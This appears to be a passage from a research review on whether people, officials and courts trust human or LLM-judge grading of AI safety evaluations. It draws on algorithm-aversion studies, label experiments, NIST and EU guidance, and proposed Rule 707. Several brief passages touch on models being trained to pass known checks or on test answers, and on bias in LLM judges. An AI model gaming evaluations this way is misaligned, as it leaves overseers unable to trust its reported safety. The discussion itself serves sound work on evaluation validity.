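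The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* splits the studies into four groups. The figures below leave out eight outlying effects. The prediction interval is the range in which about four in five new studies in the same group should fall. The last column is not from the meta-analysis and gives an example of a grading task that could belong in each group.

| AI seen as more capable? | Personalization seen as necessary? | d (positive favours AI) | 80% prediction interval | Possible grading task |
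|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 | Searching thousands of agent logs for a forbidden command |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 | Tracking warning signs through one user's months of chats |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 | Deciding whether a reply was right for one suicidal user |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 | Judging whether a plan for a weapon would work |

Most safety grading needs little personalization, because a rubric is meant to give the same answer the same grade whoever asked the question. Whether readers prefer a human grader should then depend mainly on whether they think people grade better, and there is some evidence for either view. In *OOD-MMSafe* (2026), an automated grader was consistent with three AI safety experts 86.5% of the time on 100 sampled items, but the experts were stricter because the program sometimes rewarded safety-related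 words in answers that buried the crucial warning at the end. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), however, 27 clinicians rated chatbot replies for concerning behaviour, and a clinician's ratings correlated better with the LLM judge's (0.49) than with another clinician's (0.41).

People can also disagree about whether a task is personal. In MIT Sloan's example, a recruiter may see screening résumés as routine, while applicants see their own applications as very personal. Similarly, a developer with 10,000 transcripts to score may see grading as routine, while a parent whose child had one of those conversations may see it as personal and want a person to have read the transcript.

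The evidence for the framework relies on coders, rather than the studies' participants, to rate how capable AI seemed in each context and how much personalization the task needed. The coders probably shared many of the participants' attitudes to machines, which would make the framework look better at predicting the participants' preferences than it is. The included articles also run only to 2022, before most people had used a capable chatbot.

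### A smaller average, and mostly against experts

A second meta-analysis from the same year, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) by Zehnle and colleagues, found a milder aversion. It pooled 440 effects from 76,142 participants in consumer research and related fields, and the average d was −0.21. At that size, a random person responding to the human gives a more favourable response than a random person responding to the AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion.

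The average conceals a great deal of variation. The *Descriptive Statistics* that accompany the meta-analysis put the 95% prediction interval for a new study at −1.20 to 0.78, which runs from strong aversion to strong appreciation. Nobody could use −0.21 to forecast how regulators would respond to a particular risk finding. The comparisons between kinds of study are more informative:

| Studies in which | d (negative favours the human) |
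|---|---|
| the human was an expert | −0.27 |
| the human was not an expert | 0.01 |
| the AI performed worse than the human | −0.53 |
| the AI performed equally well | −0.23 |
| the AI performed better | −0.11 |
| the AI had extensive autonomy | −0.28 |
| the AI had limited autonomy | −0.05 |

When the human was not an expert, the aversion disappeared. This matches the moderation experiment, in which experts beat the algorithm but contractors did not reliably do so. Together, the two results are decent evidence that the public prefers expert judgment rather than human judgment as such. A developer that hires crowd workers to check an automated grader may get more accurate labels, but should not expect much extra credibility.

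Participants preferred a human to an equally good AI, although someone who cared only about accuracy would be indifferent. Some of the preference may come from other considerations, such as wanting someone who can answer for the verdict. But participants may also have doubted that the two were equally good, and in the studies where the AI was better, the remaining aversion was too small to distinguish from zero.

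The near-zero figure for limited autonomy suggests that people object much more to a machine making the decision than to one helping with it. On this evidence, an evaluator could use an LLM judge to find suspicious transcripts, let experts decide what they mean, and lose little of the experts' credibility.

Zehnle and colleagues also found that aversion is shrinking. In studies before 2010, people rated the machine's competence or performance lower than the human's (d = −0.51), but in studies since 2020 they rated it no lower on average (d = 0.02). In the recent studies, people still felt somewhat more negative about AI (−0.17) and were less inclined to choose it or act on its advice (−0.19). So an official might accept that an automated grader is competent and still prefer to cite a panel of experts.

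The meta-analysis also reports that effects shrink in more realistic studies, but its detailed results seem to support this only weakly. The average effect was −0.14 for actual behaviour and −0.23 for other measures, a difference that could be due to chance. Field studies found slightly more aversion than the rest (−0.25 against −0.21). The data end in 2023, so the trend since then is unknown.

### A human label can lower the reader's guard

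A source label can change how carefully people read a text as well as how much they trust it. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed 505 Americans 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as claiming that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each participant saw one of four source labels on every comment, or no label. The comments were the same under every label, and people had written all of them with AI assistance.

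| Source label | Trust in the commenter (1–5) | Perceived logical accuracy of fallacious comments (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.69 | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.06 | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.93 | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.83 | 2.40 |

Comments labelled "human" earned more trust than comments with no label, while those labelled "AI" earned about as much trust as unlabelled ones. Participants rated sound comments much the same under every label. More worryingly, they rated fallacious comments almost a full point higher when they believed that a person had written them or led the writing. They also finished about 11% sooner and were no less confident.

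The two mixed labels are relevant to the phrase "human-reviewed". Participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas polished by a machine, and "AI with human assistance" to mean a machine's ideas refined by a person. An automated grader with a human spot check resembles the second description, and that label received no significantly more trust than "AI" alone. Developers who want credit for human involvement therefore have an incentive to describe the process as if people led it. However, the trust scores for the two mixed labels were too close to establish a difference between them, and writing a comment is different from grading.

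In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded where 40 participants without medical training looked as they read answers to health questions. Professionals wrote some of the answers and GPT-4o wrote the others, but the labels showing authorship were sometimes false. Participants trusted answers labelled as human slightly more than those labelled as AI (3.80 against 3.67 out of 5). They also spent more of their attention on the label when it was human, and looked more closely at the answer when the label was AI. This agrees with the quicker reading that Nahar and colleagues observed.

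Participants in this study trusted the GPT-4o answers more than the professionals' answers (3.85 against 3.62), regardless of the label. The wording of an answer affected trust more than its attributed source did, just as agreement with the outcome mattered more than the process in the moderation experiment.

Both studies measured people's opinions of a text or its author, which may not predict whether the text persuades them. Nahar and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Gallegos and colleagues in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A reader could likewise report trusting a machine-graded finding less and still believe it.

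If human labels do reduce scrutiny, they are most dangerous when the finding is wrong. The invented panel that endorsed a false 3% failure rate would then do a second kind of harm by making readers less likely to notice inconsistencies in the report.

### When readers do not believe that a person was involved

These experiments work only if participants believe the label they are given. In *Same Feedback, Different Source*, Morris and Maes (2026) gave 148 people an online programming tutorial with feedback on their work, all written by one AI model. Some participants received the feedback within seconds and knew that it came from an AI. Others received it after a minute, attributed either to an AI or to a human teaching assistant. The delay mattered because people expect a person to take longer, and earlier studies had often failed to separate the effect of the source from the effect of the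 wait.

Of the 50 people told that a teaching assistant had written their feedback, 23 (46%) did not believe it. Those who believed it or were unsure spent 28% longer on the tasks than people who got equally slow feedback from an acknowledged AI, but the difference did not meet the strict significance threshold the researchers had set in advance to allow for testing several outcomes. The disbelievers wrote shorter and simpler programs than people who knew they were dealing with an AI, and 26% of them said they had skimmed the feedback, compared with 7% to 10% in the other groups.

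Morris and Maes rightly treat this split as exploratory, because they assigned the label at random but participants decided for themselves whether to believe it. Believers and disbelievers had similar experience and similar attitudes to AI, but they may have differed in some unmeasured way, such as a general suspicion of researchers. The disbelievers were also correct, because there was no teaching assistant.

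Still, the result suggests that unsupported claims of human review are risky. When a system card calls thousands of results "human-reviewed", readers may wonder who had time to read them. If they conclude that nobody did, they might trust the finding less than if the developer had plainly said that a program graded it. A developer could avoid this by saying who read what, for example that four named toxicologists read 300 of the 10,000 answers before seeing the automated grades.

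### Penalties for relying on a machine

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, ran a field experiment on the kind of reputational concern central to Weitzner's model. Almog hired 450 US freelancers to sort images with the help of an AI's recommendations. A human resources specialist would then rate the workers, and the best could win a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy, but for some workers also saw how often they had switched their answer to match the AI's.

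Workers switched in 26.2% of cases when their reliance was visible and 30.5% when it was private. Accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4% when reliance was visible. The workers knew the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be on the same task with the same AI, so they should have gained nothing by looking independent. Telling them that the specialist had heard about their strong track records did not restore their use of the AI.

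Their fear was reasonable. Almog later had returning workers rate one another, and paid them according to the accuracy of the worker they were eventually paired with. They still gave lower ratings to workers who relied more on the AI. Following its advice three more times lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. Almog also cites a 2025 experiment in which physicians judged colleagues who relied on generative AI to have weaker clinical skills.

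Almog's experiment is the best evidence that image concerns can produce a preference for human judgment even when everyone involved has agreed to care about accuracy. It concerns how others regard the person who uses the machine, so it applies more to officials and evaluators than to the public reading their reports. The loss was under three percentage points, on a task where nobody's career depended on the result.

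People being checked also respond to who is checking them. In an experiment by Protte and Mir Djawadi, participants privately saw a random number and reported it, earning more for higher reports. A person or a machine might then verify the report and impose a fine for a lie. When the rules of verification were clear, people cheated about equally under both. When the rules were vague, they cheated more under the machine, and tended either to be completely honest or to claim the maximum. For AI evaluations, this suggests that an automated check need not deter developers less than human auditors do, provided that developers know how the check works. However, a developer that knows exactly what the check looks for can train a model to pass it.

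### AI models also favour work labelled human

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) tested whether an LLM judge could correct for readers' bias towards human work. They used passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles, and GPT-4's versions of the same exercises. They asked 556 people and 13 AI models which passage better matched a given style.

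| Labels shown | People choosing the AI's passage | Models choosing the AI's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The bias, measured as the gap between the last two rows, was 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for the models. A follow-up in which 14 models judged one another's writing found a gap of 25.8 points, and neutral wording ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored") did not remove the effect. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned the bias from human writing and from the human preferences used in their training.

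Sun and colleagues likewise found that all eight of their LLM judges rated health answers as more trustworthy when they were labeled as human. But labels barely affected the three models that Nahar and colleagues tested on logical fallacies. The tasks may explain the difference. A fallacy is a definite error that a model can find in the text, whereas literary style and trustworthiness leave more room for an impression of the author. Much safety grading requires similar impressions. Source labels are easy to remove before an automated grader sees the material, and a developer that asks a model to weigh expert opinions against automated scores should not tell it which is which.

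### What the experiments can show about professional readers

These experiments show that an attribution can change people's responses when nothing else differs, a causal effect that polls cannot demonstrate. However, the participants were mostly paid volunteers with no responsibility for the outcome, and Pan and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to experts. A regulator, by contrast, can ask for transcripts, question the graders and compare different developers' reports.

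Professional experience might strengthen the preference for human judgment. Protte and Mir Djawadi's review reports that aversion to algorithms is often stronger among experts in the relevant field, and the physicians in Almog's account fit that pattern. However, *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) found no detectable difference between 40 researchers and 23 other users of an AI literature-review tool in how far they trusted its summaries without human checking. The average rating was 3.02 out of 5. A sample that small could miss a moderate difference, and the question was about summaries, not grades.

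Participants in these experiments could also see more than a regulator usually can. Nahar and colleagues showed people the whole comment, so the label gave them no useful information about its logic. Readers of a system card usually can't see the graded answers, so they can treat the grader's identity as evidence of whether the figure is right without being biased. The label could therefore influence professionals more than it did participants in these experiments.

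Readers may pay less attention to the source of a finding when they see no competing finding beside it, and regulators often read one finding at a time. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* reports two experiments in which participants considered an employee's refusal to help a selfish colleague, a case that most people found hard to call right or wrong. When participants saw a single manager's verdict, they accepted it as readily from an AI as from a human. When they saw two conflicting verdicts, they preferred the AI's only if the AI approved of the refusal and the human condemned it. A regulator comparing an automated grade with an expert's might likewise be influenced by which of the two is more lenient.

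It would be hard to recruit enough professional readers for a direct experiment. Researchers would need about 215 people for each label to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.27, the average aversion when the human is an expert, and few countries have that many officials who read AI risk evaluations. Showing each official several findings under different labels would require far fewer people, but it would also draw attention to the labels. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, aversion was twice as large when the same people judged both the human and the AI as when they judged only one.

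## What regulators, evaluators and the public say they require

The attribution experiments include few officials, but officials write guidance and draft rules, and some have told interviewers what they look for in an evaluation. Evaluators have also given interviews, and members of the public can comment on proposed regulations. These groups often ask for independence from the developer or for results that someone else could repeat. They mention human grading less often, usually as a check on automated grading.

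### Official guidance on automated scoring

The most direct advice is in a July 2026 guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, written for outside evaluators who test models with existing benchmarks. The Network wants evaluators to have a reason for choosing automated grading. It warns that automation can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable", leading evaluators to measure a convenient proxy instead of what they meant to measure.

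Suppose a team wants to know whether a model could help a novice grow a dangerous bacterium. Watching novices try is slow, and their attempts are hard to score, while a test of 200 multiple-choice questions on microbiology takes minutes. A team that has already decided to automate will probably choose the questions, and its scores will accurately measure what the model knows about microbiology rather than whether it could help a novice. Human validation wouldn't reveal the problem, because a person marking the same answers would agree with the program every time. Someone with expertise has to examine the choice of test before grading starts.

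When evaluators switch from human to automated grading, the Network asks them to validate the automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. It considers this one of the most important changes in procedure. The Network does not specify a minimum sample size, a pass mark or who the human graders should be, so an evaluator could satisfy the wording by having two junior staff grade 50 answers.

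When failures are rare, a representative sample also contains too few of them to show how often the grader misses them. An evaluator can address this by sampling flagged and passed answers at different rates. If an automated grader flags 100 of 10,000 answers, people could read all 100 and a random tenth of the 9,900 it passed. If they find two unsafe answers among those 990, the grader probably missed around 20 in total, since each one found represents about ten. That estimate is rough, because finding two is statistically compatible with anything from two to about 70 missed answers overall. But people have read only 1,090 answers instead of 10,000, and the report can give the miss rate with a range that reflects the uncertainty.

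The Network also makes smaller demands. Evaluators should use the same rubric and graders for every model they compare, and check the grader for bias. If they revise the rubric or procedure after seeing early results, they should record what they changed, why, and how the scores moved. The Network thinks automated evaluation works well as a baseline or screening tool alongside periodic human review, so it doesn't ask people to grade everything.

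However, the guide does not cover tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, tests of agents, studies of how likely a model is to misbehave, expert assessment of specialized work, uplift trials or the interpretation of results. These make up a large part of AI risk evaluation. Applying the guide's advice on validation to them would be sensible, since it is harder to grade whether an answer helps with a harm than whether it is correct. But a developer could skip validation on its refusal tests without going against any of the Network's recommendations.

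The Network's guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, which was released as a draft on January 30, 2026, and was open for comment until March 31. No final version appears to have replaced it, and the guide still links to the draft. NIST's practices are voluntary and aim to make evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. NIST accepts that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, but suggests that they may be particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or resources. It also asked commenters when automated benchmarks are more or less useful than other kinds of evaluation. A comment from Princeton urged NIST to make reliability a separate objective, arguing that accuracy is necessary but not enough.

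Other NIST work also tries to make results more trustworthy by means other than human grading. In the report AI 800-3, NIST fitted statistical models to the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks to better estimate their accuracy and the uncertainty of those estimates. NIST has announced a voluntary programme that tests models on blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Hiding the test data stops developers from training their models on the answers, a form of cheating that neither human nor automated graders would notice from a model's responses alone.

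European rules carry more legal weight. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial testing, and a Code of Practice gives the details. The Network notes that Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the score reflects the model and not a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds outside test conditions) and reproducibility.

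Human grading can help with the first of these requirements, for instance when a person notices that the program has marked a harmful answer as safe. It helps less with reproducibility, because a second panel of experts may grade the same answers differently, as might have happened with Anthropic's chemistry specialists, while the same program with the same settings should give much the same result. A developer that relied on expert opinion alone would have to record the experts' rubric and reasoning in enough detail for a new panel to repeat the grading.

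### Courts and output that nobody can cross-examine

Judges have been deciding whose opinion counts as evidence for longer than AI regulators have. Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's testimony to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. The other side can then cross-examine the expert. Rule 702 also applies to any AI tool the expert relies on.

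The difficulty comes when no expert is involved. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and has no idea how it works. Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply to such a witness. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes, in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

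The committee that Furman chairs proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. The first draft would have applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting.

Some commenters wanted to require a human expert in every case. Others argued that unbiased validation tests could show a system to be reliable, or that future AI might validate itself. The committee preferred a compromise. Its redraft would ordinarily require a party to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but would let the court rely on other proof in exceptional circumstances. An accompanying note mentions convincing validation tests and objective studies that show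 a low rate of error.

Under the redraft, the expert has to explain the system, but nobody has to redo its work by hand. Having a person involved is not enough. The note says that a technician who types in a question and prints the answer may know nothing about whether the answer is valid. A manager who signs off on an automated safety score without knowing how the grader works is in much the same position.

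The note also lists what a judge would usually consider, and most of it could apply directly to an automated grader. The list includes whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether someone can reproduce or audit its output, whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether the opposing side can get access. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually exclude that result, but an expert can overcome this by describing the training and showing through validation studies that errors are rare.

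If a state sued a developer and offered an LLM judge's finding that 3% of a chatbot's replies to teenagers encouraged self-harm, the redraft would ordinarily require an expert to explain the LLM judge and show how it performed on similar conversations. The state could instead have clinicians read the conversations and testify to what they found, and Rule 702 would then apply to the clinicians. That would be slower, but the developer's lawyers could ask the clinician who graded any particular reply to explain the grade, and jurors could watch the clinician defend it.

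Furman's committee is concerned about the loss of such questioning because AI output that a judge has admitted may be harder to challenge than a live witness. It suggests that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. The committee therefore fears that people will trust machines too much. This concern weakens the claim that audiences always prefer a human verdict, and fits better with the experiments in which people followed advice more readily when they thought it came from an algorithm.

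Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend action on it and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the earliest the rule could take effect was more than three years away. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a submission to the committee, describes an October 2026 symposium on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

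Parties can still try to introduce AI output without an expert. Some critics feared that Rule 707 would encourage this, but the law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports. The rules also govern trials, so they would not bind an agency deciding whether to restrict a model. They are useful here because they show that experienced judges of evidence want someone who can explain the machine or, failing that, unusually good test results.

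### What evaluators and policy staff told interviewers

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, interviewed ten experts from companies, non-profits and government, including people who design evaluations, write reports on them and study policy. Three said people judge an evaluator's trustworthiness informally, from impressions of the evaluator's work and reputation. Two said policymakers often read evaluation reports only at a high level, because they lack time and technical understanding. Evaluation reports seem to be more useful to other evaluators than to policymaking.

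If that is right, an official may care more about who produced the report than about how the grading was done. An official who trusts an institute is unlikely to ask whether a person or an LLM judge scored its tests. A new evaluator without a reputation has to earn trust in other ways, such as publishing its validation results. But those results are technical, and a hurried reader is likely to skip them.

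Readers who want more than a reputation to rely on often can't find it. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on leading models, published between 2023 and 2025, and 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies. They scored what the documents disclosed or asked others to disclose, not how good the evaluations were.

| Information about the evaluators | Frameworks that ask for it (of 21) | Reports that give any (of 20) |
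|---|---|---|
| Who they are | 11 | 12 |
| Their access to the model and their resources | 2 | 7 |
| How they were chosen and paid, and their conflicts of interest | 8 | 3 |

Even these figures overstate how much the reports disclosed about evaluators. The 12 reports described the evaluators' expertise, but only three gave their background, such as a record of earlier evaluations. The three reports in the last row mostly covered the contracts of people whose test results were compared with the model's, and gave little information about the evaluators themselves. One interviewee said that report writers leave out such details because they lack time or think the technical description already shows the quality of the work.

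The EU scored best among the governments. Staufer and colleagues found that the AI Act and the third draft of the Code of Practice together covered everything on their list, including evaluators' access, their independence and outside review of their methods. The final Code may differ from that draft. The EU texts were one of only two entries that covered access, and limited access restricts what any outside evaluator can find. A panel of eminent virologists given two days with a heavily safeguarded model may find less than a program run for a month on a version without safeguards.

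*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) draws on more recent interviews with technical and policy staff who use evaluation results. The interviews took place between February and April 2026 and were meant to inform the design of a standard format for reporting results. The paper gives the number of interviews as 12 in most places and ten in others. It lists 12 participants: six from industry, four from government and two from civil society or academia. Two of the four officials ran evaluations at an agency with no regulatory role, and another was a policy assistant in Europe. The interviews are therefore better evidence about people who produce and interpret evaluations than about regulators who must act on them.

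The interviewers asked what participants were trying to decide, what information they needed, what was usually missing and whether they ever had to evaluate an evaluation. The interview guide had no question about whether they preferred human or automated grading, although several questions gave them room to raise it. Ten participants raised or discussed a different problem, that a single score hides the parts of a benchmark it came from. If a model scores 90% on a safety test, a reader can't tell whether its failures were spread evenly across topics or came from answering every question about one weapon.

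Reuel and colleagues then applied their format to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They looked for the settings another evaluator would need to repeat each result, such as the maximum length of an answer and the "temperature", which controls how much randomness the model uses. At least one setting was missing from 96.5% of the model and benchmark combinations they checked. In 180 cases where both outsiders and developers had published results for the same model and benchmark, outsiders reported 16.6% of these settings on average, and developers reported none.

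Such gaps can matter more than the choice of grader. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for a model listed as Llama 3.2, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Human graders would not have prevented this discrepancy, because checking which letter a model chose needs no judgment. The two organizations may have run the model with different settings or tested different versions under the same name. More than 98% of the combinations in the collection had results from only one party, so readers can seldom notice such a conflict.

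Both interview studies used small samples, and Reuel and colleagues recruited through their own networks. People who already care about how evaluators report results are more likely than most to want fuller reports. The interviews are good evidence that these concerns exist, but they can't show how many officials share them.

### The evidence that reaches US agencies

People's submissions to regulators are a more practical sign of what they expect regulators to accept. US agencies must usually invite and consider public comments on the rules they propose. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, and extracted the sources each comment cited.

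Preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, made up 41.9% of the commenters' citations to research articles. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Every kind of commenter cited preprints, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for comment length and repeated comments from the same organizations. The researchers did not record whether the cited research relied on human or automated grading.

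Peer review is a form of human checking in which independent experts read a paper before a journal accepts it. Commenters who want to influence AI policy evidently think a paper can be worth citing without it. They may have little choice, because AI research moves quickly and peer review takes months. Regulators could face the same trade-off if a model is due for release in two weeks and a full expert review of the safety findings would take two months.

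Just over half of the 779 commenting organizations also cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 54.8% of all self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64.1% of the papers were preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities. Tran and colleagues treat this difference as a lead for further study, but it means that much of the company research in these comments had not been externally reviewed or published when regulators received it.

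Agencies may also use comments for reasons other than accuracy. Tran and colleagues cite a survey in which former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. They also cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love attributes this to agencies acknowledging comments to build a record that will hold up in court. An agency might likewise cite an expert panel mainly to protect its decision from a legal challenge, in which case the panel would add to the decision's legitimacy without changing it.

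The research is also an example of automated grading that readers can check, because the paper reports who did what and how often they were wrong. Tran and colleagues used one language model to extract citations and compared the results with comments they had annotated by hand. The model found about 90% of the sentences that cited a source, and about 82% of the sentences it returned were correct. For citations that were hard to classify, they used a second model and kept its answer only when its reported confidence was high, which was about half the time. People classified the rest. In a check of 623 kept answers, 620 were right.

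Members of the public are mostly missing from this record. The researchers excluded 10,452 short submissions as unlikely to contain much substance, and individuals had sent about 80% of them. Excluding them was reasonable for a study of citations, but these people may have had clear views on who should test AI without having research to cite.

### What users understood on a public risk dashboard

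Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) asked a wider group what they understood about risk scores, but not whom they trusted. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* describes the website they built, which grades 18 models on four kinds of risk from the EU's Code of Practice: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Programs score the models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. Users can see which benchmarks lie behind a grade, change how much a model's capability counts, and switch from average to worst-case scores.

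Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B have almost the same average safety score, about 72 out of 100. In the worst-case score, which counts only a model's worst response to each item, Llama falls to 36 and Gemma to 50. A reader who saw only the averages would think the two models equally safe, whether people or software had graded the answers.

Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to explore the site and then rate 13 statements about it from 1 to 5. These are the numbers who gave a 4 or 5, broadly meaning that they agreed:

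| Subject of the statement | Participants who agreed (of 21) |
|---|---|
| What the score means | 20 |
| Whether a higher score is better or worse | 20 |
| Finding the sources, methods and limitations | 15 |
| What is missing from the evidence | 12 |
| Whether a score is enough to call an organization safe | 12 |
| What the score does not represent | 10 |

Nearly all participants thought they could read the score, but fewer than half thought they knew what it left out. The share who actually knew might be smaller, because the survey asked people whether they understood and did not test them. The participants were a convenience sample, so the results are weak evidence about the public at large. Still, they suggest that access to the evidence is not enough to make readers cautious.

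None of the 13 statements concerned who had graded the answers, although the grading had some weaknesses that participants could have found relevant. Emmerson and colleagues compared two LLM judges with two people on about 95 responses and found that they agreed about as well as the people agreed with each other. However, only five of those responses concerned loss of control, too few to draw useful conclusions about that category. One of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to score 12 of the sampled responses, ten of them in the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A human or another program has to score the dangerous material that an automated grader refuses.

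Human review also found a problem that measuring agreement between graders would have missed. The researchers had used a model to rewrite the benchmark items so that the tested models couldn't rely on having memorized them. One person then judged whether 96 rewritten items still tested the same harm. Overall, 83% did, but only 67% of the manipulation items did. Even if the LLM judges had graded every answer to the items that failed this check correctly, they would have measured the wrong thing, which is the danger the Network warned about.

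### Human graders or independent ones

None of these sources makes people choose between human grading and independent testing, although a developer or regulator with a limited budget often has to. Human reviewers can work for the developer, and an independent institute can use a program, so there are four basic arrangements:

| Who tests and how | Main attraction | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own experts read the answers | They understand context and know the model | They may favour their employer |
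| The developer's program grades the answers | It can apply one rubric to every answer | Outsiders usually can't rerun it |
| Outside experts read the answers | They combine expertise with independence | They may see only what the developer shares |
| An outside institute runs a validated program | Others can repeat the test | It may miss faults that the rubric leaves out |

Most people would presumably prefer outside experts who read every answer, if they didn't have to pay for it. At three minutes per answer, reading 10,000 answers once takes 500 hours, and a second reader doubles that. The choice between the developer's own experts and an outside institute that uses automated grading is harder and more useful.

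The official texts favour the outside institute on most points. It can meet the Network's requirement for validation and the Code's for reproducibility, and Furman's committee would have judges consider independent evaluation, among other factors. The institute would still need people to label the validation sample and an expert to explain the grader. The developer's experts might be better at noticing unlisted faults, but nothing in these texts suggests that using human judges makes up for a lack of independence.

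The public's preference is harder to guess. Some participants in the moderation experiment by Pan and colleagues suspected paid reviewers of serving the platform, but few mentioned independence when they praised the expert panel's impartiality. People may assume that experts are independent unless told otherwise. If so, a developer could gain credibility by advertising its experts and saying little about who pays them.

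A poll could separate a preference for human graders from a preference for independent ones by varying both features. Each respondent would read one of four descriptions, in which either scientists or a computer program, from either the company or an outside institute, had graded a model's answers. We would learn much less from asking "Should humans check AI safety tests?", because that question includes no alternative or cost and lets respondents imagine a careful, impartial reviewer.

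Even a well-designed poll records only what people say, and there is reason to doubt that this matches what they do. Tran and colleagues observe that AI companies call for "evidence-based policymaking", but comments from universities and civil society organizations contained more than twice as many citations as comments of equal length from businesses. Officials could be just as inconsistent. An official might tell an interviewer that expert review is essential, then accept an automated score from a trusted institute to meet a deadline.

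A better test would give officials a short automated finding about a model and a fixed budget for checking it. For the same price, they could have experts read 300 of the answers, have a second laboratory rerun the evaluation, or get the full transcripts and the grader's error rates. Officials who want human judgment for its own sake would still choose the expert reading after learning that the grader matches the experts. Those who mainly distrust the developer would choose the second laboratory.

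## How often automated graders agree with people

Many papers on AI safety tests now report the validation that official guidance asks for. They measure how often an automated grader gives the same label as a few people, usually on a few dozen to a few hundred responses. This agreement does not establish that the grader is right, and it depends heavily on who the people were and what they had to decide.

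### How the comparison works

In the usual design, researchers draw a sample of responses and ask at least two people to label each one using the rubric, separately and without seeing the automated grader's label. They merge the human labels into one reference set, by majority vote or by discussing disagreements. The grader labels the same responses, and the researchers measure its agreement with the reference set, normally using Cohen's kappa.

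They also report how well the people agreed with one another. This is the usual standard for judging a grader, because a grader can't agree with two people when they disagree with each other. If two careful readers reach a kappa of only 0.60, the rubric is vague or the cases are hard. A grader that reaches 0.60 with each of them has done as well as a person.

Agreement between people is too lenient a standard when the grader is compared with their combined label. Suppose three people label 100 responses and split two to one on 12 of them, with each person the odd one out four times. Any two people then disagree on eight responses, but each disagrees with the majority on only four. By the same reasoning, if people reach a kappa of 0.80 with one another, each reaches about 0.90 with the majority. A grader that scores 0.80 against that majority therefore disagrees with it about twice as often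 as a typical person does, even though its kappa is the same as the one reported between people. The result is similar when two people settle their differences by discussion and give way equally often.

This correction is slightly biased against the judge, because each person's own vote helps decide the majority. A fairer comparison would leave out one person at a time and measure how well that person and the judge each match the others.

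Some researchers ask people to rate an automated grader's verdicts instead of collecting independent labels. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, four people rated how appropriate GPT-5-mini's verdicts were on 250 responses. The reported correlation was 0.82, but the raters saw each verdict before forming an opinion and may have accepted some they would not have reached themselves. Shi and colleagues found a large effect of this kind when they showed raters a model's candidate answers. This method measures how acceptable the grader's verdicts look to people, which is closer to credibility than to accuracy.

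### Results that favour automated grading

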